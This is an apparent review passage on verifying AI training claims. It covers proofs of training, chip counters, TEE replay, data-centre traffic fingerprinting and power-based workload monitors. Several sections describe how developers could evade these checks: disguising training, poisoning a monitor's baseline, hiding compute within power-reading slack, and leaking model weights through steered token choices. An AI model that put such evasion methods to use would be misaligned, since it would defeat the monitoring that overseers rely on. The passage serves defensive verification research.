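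A valid proof that a model produced an answer may still mislead a verifier about the model's size. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a developer keeps a large architecture but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model.

### A design for large training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to extend proofs of training to the largest models. The prover would commit to its work throughout the run but prove only randomly chosen pieces of it. The proofs would follow the GPU's floating-point arithmetic.

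Before training, the prover publishes a hash of the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training procedure. The specification includes the architecture, the random seeds and the order in which the chips add numbers. The specification stays private, so the verifier learns little more than the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. As a first test, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the prover runs one training step on them and proves that it did so.

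During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The hashes form a chain, like the records in Training Witnesses. A device on the network cables separately hashes the data passing between machines, so the verifier has a record that the prover did not make.

The verifier commits to a secret random number before the run and reveals it only once the chain is final. The number determines which steps, layers and individual values the prover must prove, so the prover cannot cheat only in the parts that won't be checked. For each challenge, the prover reloads the stored weights and repeats the relevant calculations on its GPUs. A proof program then checks that the results match the earlier commitments and recalculates a sample of the results, rounding exactly as the GPU would.

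Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, which is affordable only because of the sampling. If 1% of the values in a matrix are false, the chance that 4,605 random picks miss all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling cuts the work by a factor of roughly 100,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest the following mix of challenges for a $100 million run of a model with 405 billion weights:

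| What the prover has to prove | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A whole training step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The proofs would thus take about 0.3% of the training budget, and the changes to training itself an estimated 2–10%. Most of that 2–10% comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that the prover can reproduce its results exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part at 1.6–8.2%, but on a 7-billion-weight model using eight GPUs. The figures for the 405-billion-weight model are projections, and they leave out a common way of splitting layers between chips, for which the existing fixed-order settings reduce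 communication speed by 64–89%.

They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if 13 open problems are solved. They consider one of these problems especially risky. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of a training step, which computes the changes to the weights, for a language model in native floating-point arithmetic. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol, so the 36-month estimate looks optimistic to anyone unsure that this step can be proved. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title that includes the words "proposals and challenges".

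The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many leading models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe all three as additions to the design, but a developer could not use the design for a typical leading model until at least some of these additions exist.

#### What the sampling can catch

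Random challenges are good at finding widespread cheating. If 1% of the steps are false, a check of 1,000 randomly chosen steps has about a 0.004% chance of missing all of them. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same check would miss it 99% of the time. Proving 1,000 whole steps would also cost $14 million, and the cheaper mix of challenges above gives a weaker guarantee.

Compute limits are easier to check because a developer would have to falsify a lot to hide a large amount of compute. A model larger than the declared one would not match the committed weights, and the network device would detect extra steps. If the developer trained on more data than it declared, some of the inputs would be missing from the committed dataset. If it used α times the declared data, Q random checks would find a missing input with probability 1 − α⁻ᑫ. If the developer in the example declared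 9 × 10²⁴ operations but used 2 × 10²⁵ by training on 2.2 times as much data, six checks would have about a 99% chance of exposing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

To show compliance with a rule about training data, the prover would run a public classifier on random samples from the committed dataset. This can show that the share of banned data is probably below some percentage, but not that it is zero.

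### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have to recalculate individual values because the quick random check of a whole matrix fails in floating-point arithmetic. They think a check that tolerated rounding could cut the largest part of the proving computation by a factor of 10 to 100.

Bitan and co-authors produced a sumcheck protocol for approximate numbers, and Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extended it to computations with many layers. Their verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact one, and almost always rejects an answer more than a larger distance Δ away. It may accept or reject an answer between the two distances.

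A dishonest prover can exploit the tolerance. In exact arithmetic, a false claim almost always produces a clear mismatch at a random point, but in approximate arithmetic the mismatch may be tiny, and the prover can shrink it a little in every round until it passes for rounding error. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the tolerances backwards from the last check, so that a large error in the output stays above the limit at every stage. They also give a zero-knowledge version.

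These theorems describe how the required resources grow, but the method's speed on a large model is still unknown. Training raises a further problem because small permitted errors in one step feed into the next. A verifier would need to know how far a developer could steer a run by staying just within the permitted error for thousands of consecutive steps.

### Mislabelled data and undeclared runs

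Even a perfect proof of training covers only the files that the developer committed to. It can show that the run used a certain dataset, but not that the developer described the dataset accurately. If a developer describes a collection of biological sequences as software logs, the commitment will preserve the false description along with the data. A proof that a public classifier found nothing banned doesn't rule out banned data that the classifier missed, and the developer can test ways of disguising such data on the classifier before committing.

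A developer could also hide training by starting from weights produced in an earlier, secret run. Shavit's rule on publicly generated starting weights would prevent this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of the weights' origin to a later upgrade.

A developer can also do a second run on separate chips that produce no commitments. No proof about the declared run would reveal it, so the verifier needs evidence about what the other chips were doing.

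## Evidence from secure chips and from sensors outside them

The verifier can learn about the other chips from records they keep of their own work, or from sensors it puts on the cables around them. A chip can count operations exactly, but its owner may tamper with it. A sensor that the verifier controls is harder to tamper with, but it only measures side effects of the computation, such as network traffic and electric current.

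### Signed compute counts

AI chips already contain counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent to other chips. Engineers use them to find slow code, and anyone running the chip can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues propose signed readings, which need a protected meter that the owner cannot reset and that keeps its count when the power goes off. The chip would sign the count with its private key, and the verifier would check the signature against a registry that lists each chip's public key and owner.

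The chip has to keep its count through a power cut. Flash memory holds its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting in fast memory and copying the total to flash every hour or so. A capacitor would supply enough energy for one last copy when the power fails.

A chip could count its clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to fake, but it goes through cycles even when much of its arithmetic hardware is waiting for data. In the running example, H100s doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could have done about 10¹⁵ at full speed. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore use enough cycles for about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a cycle count alone could not show that the developer stayed below 10²⁵ operations, although a direct count of arithmetic operations could.

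The signed counts reveal nothing about the weights or data, but they also don't show which chips worked together. To address this, chips could check each other's identities before exchanging data. But a developer who broke the protection on a few chips could use them to connect two supposedly separate clusters, because only the averaged updates to the weights would have to pass through those chips.

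Ansari compares three ways of building the meters. The first spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, which would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The second puts a guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The third adapts the existing counters, which would be cheapest and, in Ansari's view, weakest against a determined cheat. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread.

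### Confidential audits

An operation count cannot show whether a model is dangerous. To test this privately, the developer and an auditor can both load their confidential material into a trusted execution environment (TEE).

The developer and the auditor first agree on a program, and remote attestation confirms to both that the trusted execution environment (TEE) has loaded it. The developer then sends the model and the auditor sends the test, each encrypted so that only the TEE can read it. The auditor learns the agreed result without seeing the model's weights, and the test questions stay hidden from the developer.

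With a TEE, the verifier doesn't have to send the test texts to the developer, as it does with zkLLMPoT, the zero-knowledge system for test scores. A TEE could also search a committed dataset for banned sequences without revealing the list. But the audit covers only the files the developer brings. To check that those files match the actual training, the TEE has to repeat some of it.

### Replaying training inside a TEE

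*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights the company keeps secret. The customer is the verifier and the company is the prover. The main obstacle is memory, since a large model and its training state do not fit inside the TEE of an ordinary processor (CPU). AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks that do fit.

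The training run can be drawn as a grid, with the model's layers down one side and the training steps along the other. A block of this grid might cover four layers for eight steps. What enters a block determines everything computed inside it, so the prover only has to record what crosses the block's edges. These records are the values passing into and out of the block's layers at every step, plus the weights and the training algorithm's running averages at the start and end of the block. The prover keeps the records and sends hashes of them to the verifier.

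After training, the verifier picks some blocks. For each one, a TEE on the prover's premises loads the records, checks them against the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results, allowing for rounding. The verifier learns only whether the block passed. Each block's output is the next block's input, so checking one block also confirms the input to the next. Checking during training is riskier, because the prover could watch the TEE and learn which blocks the verifier tends to skip.

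With blocks of four layers and eight steps, recording slowed the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B by 21%, and checking one block took 48 seconds. Blocks of 16 steps reduced the slowdown to 18% but each took 76 seconds to check. Doing all the training inside the TEE was far slower, taking 31 times as long as normal even for a small image model.

Storage looks like a bigger problem for large runs. The smaller blocks produced 146 gigabytes of records for 2,048 training examples. At that rate a million examples would fill about 71 terabytes, and pre-training uses far more than a million.

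The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would give an 87% chance of catching a prover who skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the prover instead replaced 10% of the data, checking 20% of the blocks at random would give only a 36% chance of catching it. Checking 10% of the blocks, all in the first layers, where the data enters, would raise that to 98%. Tampering with a tenth of the weights at a single step would go undetected half the time even if the verifier checked half of all blocks.

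In this design, the customer already knows the training data because they supply it. A developer with secret data could instead commit to it, and the TEE could confirm that the sampled blocks used the committed data. To rule out the use of a few banned sequences in a single training step, the verifier would have to check every block where data enters.

In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a CPU's TEE throughout training to prove that a developer added the random noise it promised, which protects people's records. The TEE holds the model, adds the noise and updates the weights. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations, and the TEE repeats a random sample of them to check the results. Language-model training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than the same noisy training without checks, whereas running everything in the TEE slowed it by a factor of eight to nine.

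### What current chips can protect

AFTUNE and the system by Ge and colleagues both work with GPUs that have no security features. If the GPUs had good TEEs of their own, the whole run could take place inside them and the verifier would not need to replay samples. Ge and colleagues describe the support on Nvidia's chips as follows:

| Chips | Support for TEEs |
|---|---|
| V100, A100, RTX 4090 | None |
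| H100, H200 | Available, but data moving between CPU and GPU has to pass through an encrypted staging area, which slows training substantially |
| B200 | Full support across CPU and GPU |

In a large training run, the data that GPUs send each other also needs protection. The H100 has hardware to encrypt its traffic with the CPU, which is enough to protect a job on one GPU. O'Gara and colleagues say that protecting several GPUs together would probably also require encryption hardware on the fast links between them. The 3,200 H100s in the example would exchange data over such links throughout the run.

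Newer chips remove part of this obstacle, but a report from one chip's TEE still provides little evidence about a run spread over thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues list how to combine such reports as a research question. They also warn that each year of delay adds to the stock of chips without governance features. Methods that work on existing hardware are therefore especially valuable, even if they give weaker evidence.

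### When the owner is the attacker

A cloud company offers TEEs to customers who worry that its staff or an intruder might read their data. The company has little reason to physically tamper with its own servers, and would lose business if customers found out it had. A developer hiding a training run, however, has a strong reason to attack its own chips and can work on them undisturbed for months. O'Gara and colleagues say the physical security of current TEEs was not designed for this situation. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have already defeated current TEEs.

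The damage from a break-in depends on where the TEE is. If it is on the developer's premises, a break-in could expose the auditor's secret test or let the developer forge a "pass". If it is on the verifier's premises, the developer's weights are at risk instead.

One response is to put the chip in an enclosure that detects tampering. A fine mesh of wires can detect drilling, and radio waves inside the enclosure change pattern if someone opens it. Another design derives the chip's secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This design protects the chip even when it has no power, whereas a mesh needs a battery.

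Engineers developed many of these protections for smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while keeping tools out. It also has to allow repairs. If each enclosure gave even one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 3,200 chips would have almost one a day. If every alarm erased a chip's keys, the interruptions could become intolerable. A seal that only shows signs of opening avoids these interruptions, but inspectors have to visit to check it, as they would in Shavit's scheme of random chip inspections.

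O'Gara and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection that monitor one another, so that an attacker cannot study and defeat them one at a time. Replacing chips every few years helps too, if each new generation fixes the known weaknesses. These measures make cheating harder, but we don't know whether they make it hard enough to stop a state, because researchers have barely tested them on high-performance AI chips.

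### Recording traffic at the data-centre boundary

Even if a chip is perfectly sealed, both sides must trust whoever designed and made it, which rival states may be unwilling to do. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a review that found no single check on chip design and manufacturing gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They propose a device that doesn't need a processor both sides trust.

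All traffic between the data centre and the outside world has to pass through the device. It hashes the content of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over an optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre diverts some of the light to the prover, who can confirm that the device is sending only the correct hashes. The splitter is a piece of glass with no software in it, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

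The prover keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover takes the corresponding data to a private facility. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes and that the declared computation produces it. The verifier does not see the data.

The number of checks needed depends on what fraction of false records the verifier wants to be able to detect, not on the total traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, each randomly chosen record is true with probability 0.999, and the chance that 3,200 of them are all true is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The verifier would catch the prover the other 96% of the time. If only 0.01% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would catch the prover just 27% of the time, and the verifier would need about 32,000 to get back to 96%.

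Even if the device hashes the content of network traffic, a prover could hide messages in the parts that have no fixed content, such as the starting numbers of connections, or in the timing of packets. The device therefore replaces those numbers with random ones. If one side alone chose the random numbers, it could use them to send messages, so each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. To block messages hidden in timing, the device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

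The largest remaining leak is in the answers that AI models give to users. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a prover could steer those choices to carry a hidden message. Replay limits this, but rounding differences still leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. By comparison, a prover who sent messages by faking hardware failures could leak only about a thousand bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues think that making the models' calculations exactly repeatable could reduce the leak through answers towards zero.

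A boundary device makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but it does not prevent the training. The developer could still use the model inside and send out short results. The device also does little to stop hidden messages from coming in. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead puts its network device on the cables between machines, which carry the training traffic. Cankaya and colleagues say similar internal taps could strengthen their scheme.

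Their device exists only as a design. They expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Physical security would probably cost more, because the scheme fails if the prover can move data any other way, such as through a hidden radio or an employee with a hard drive.

### Recognising training from electric current

A current sensor clamped around a GPU's power cable can show what kind of work the chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stands out mainly because the chip draws noticeably less current during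 each step's weight update, when it is waiting for memory.

They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The classifier detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the one being tested. The fourth disguise mixed small updates to a few added weights into a stream of ordinary answers, and the classifier detected it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer using them would need more chips or more time.

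A monitor can't be trained on disguises that nobody has thought of yet, so the one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The permitted work consisted of a model reading prompts, a model writing answers, and an idle chip. In the test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among answers, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

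The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work it learns from. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they at least know that something is wrong. But if the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. In one experiment, Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 five-second samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training. The monitor still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

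Kimpson tested one GPU with a model of 168 million weights. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, and the recording would have to include every kind of permitted work. Nobody has shown how well the method works under those conditions.

### How much work power readings can rule out

For a compute limit, the question is instead how many operations a chip performed. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies, so energy use is an imperfect measure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operation on an Nvidia A100 could use from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves.

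A cheat can exploit this by doing the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the saved energy on hidden work. The meter then shows a total that an honest run could have produced. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most hidden work that could escape notice, as a fraction β of what the chip could do in the declared format over the same period. It is the smaller of two limits:

β = min[ h × (r₁ − r₀) / c + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

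Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy used by a declared operation, and c is the lowest energy used by a hidden one. The term b accounts for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second limit is the capacity left over, and γ is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden format.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured r₁ = 2.19, r₀ = 1.10 and c = 0.51 picojoules, and b comes to about 0.26. Hidden work in an 8-bit format runs twice as fast, so γ = 2. The worst case is a chip that is 42% busy with declared work. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, or about 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. Power readings could therefore fail to rule out hidden work of about 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could do at full capacity in the 16-bit format.

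That is an upper bound, and a real cheat may not be able to reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid 41% of the chip's capacity without raising total energy above a level consistent with honest use.

The verifier can reduce β with further information or assumptions, each added to the ones before:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
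| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles real language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, but no deployable method yet gives a verifier a trustworthy reading of it. Without that reading, re-running the work barely helps and β stays around 1.

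Even 0.059 could let the developer in the example exceed the limit undetected. At full speed, 3,200 H100s could do about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. If they behaved like the A100s in the study, power readings could miss more than 10²⁴ operations, enough to push a reported total of 9 × 10²⁴ over the limit. The study also covers only single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say extending the bound to a whole data centre is an open problem.

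Power sensors thus seem more useful for detecting forbidden training than for measuring how much computing took place. They also have to be installed in the building where the training happens. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but heat and electricity use alone do not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for such methods.
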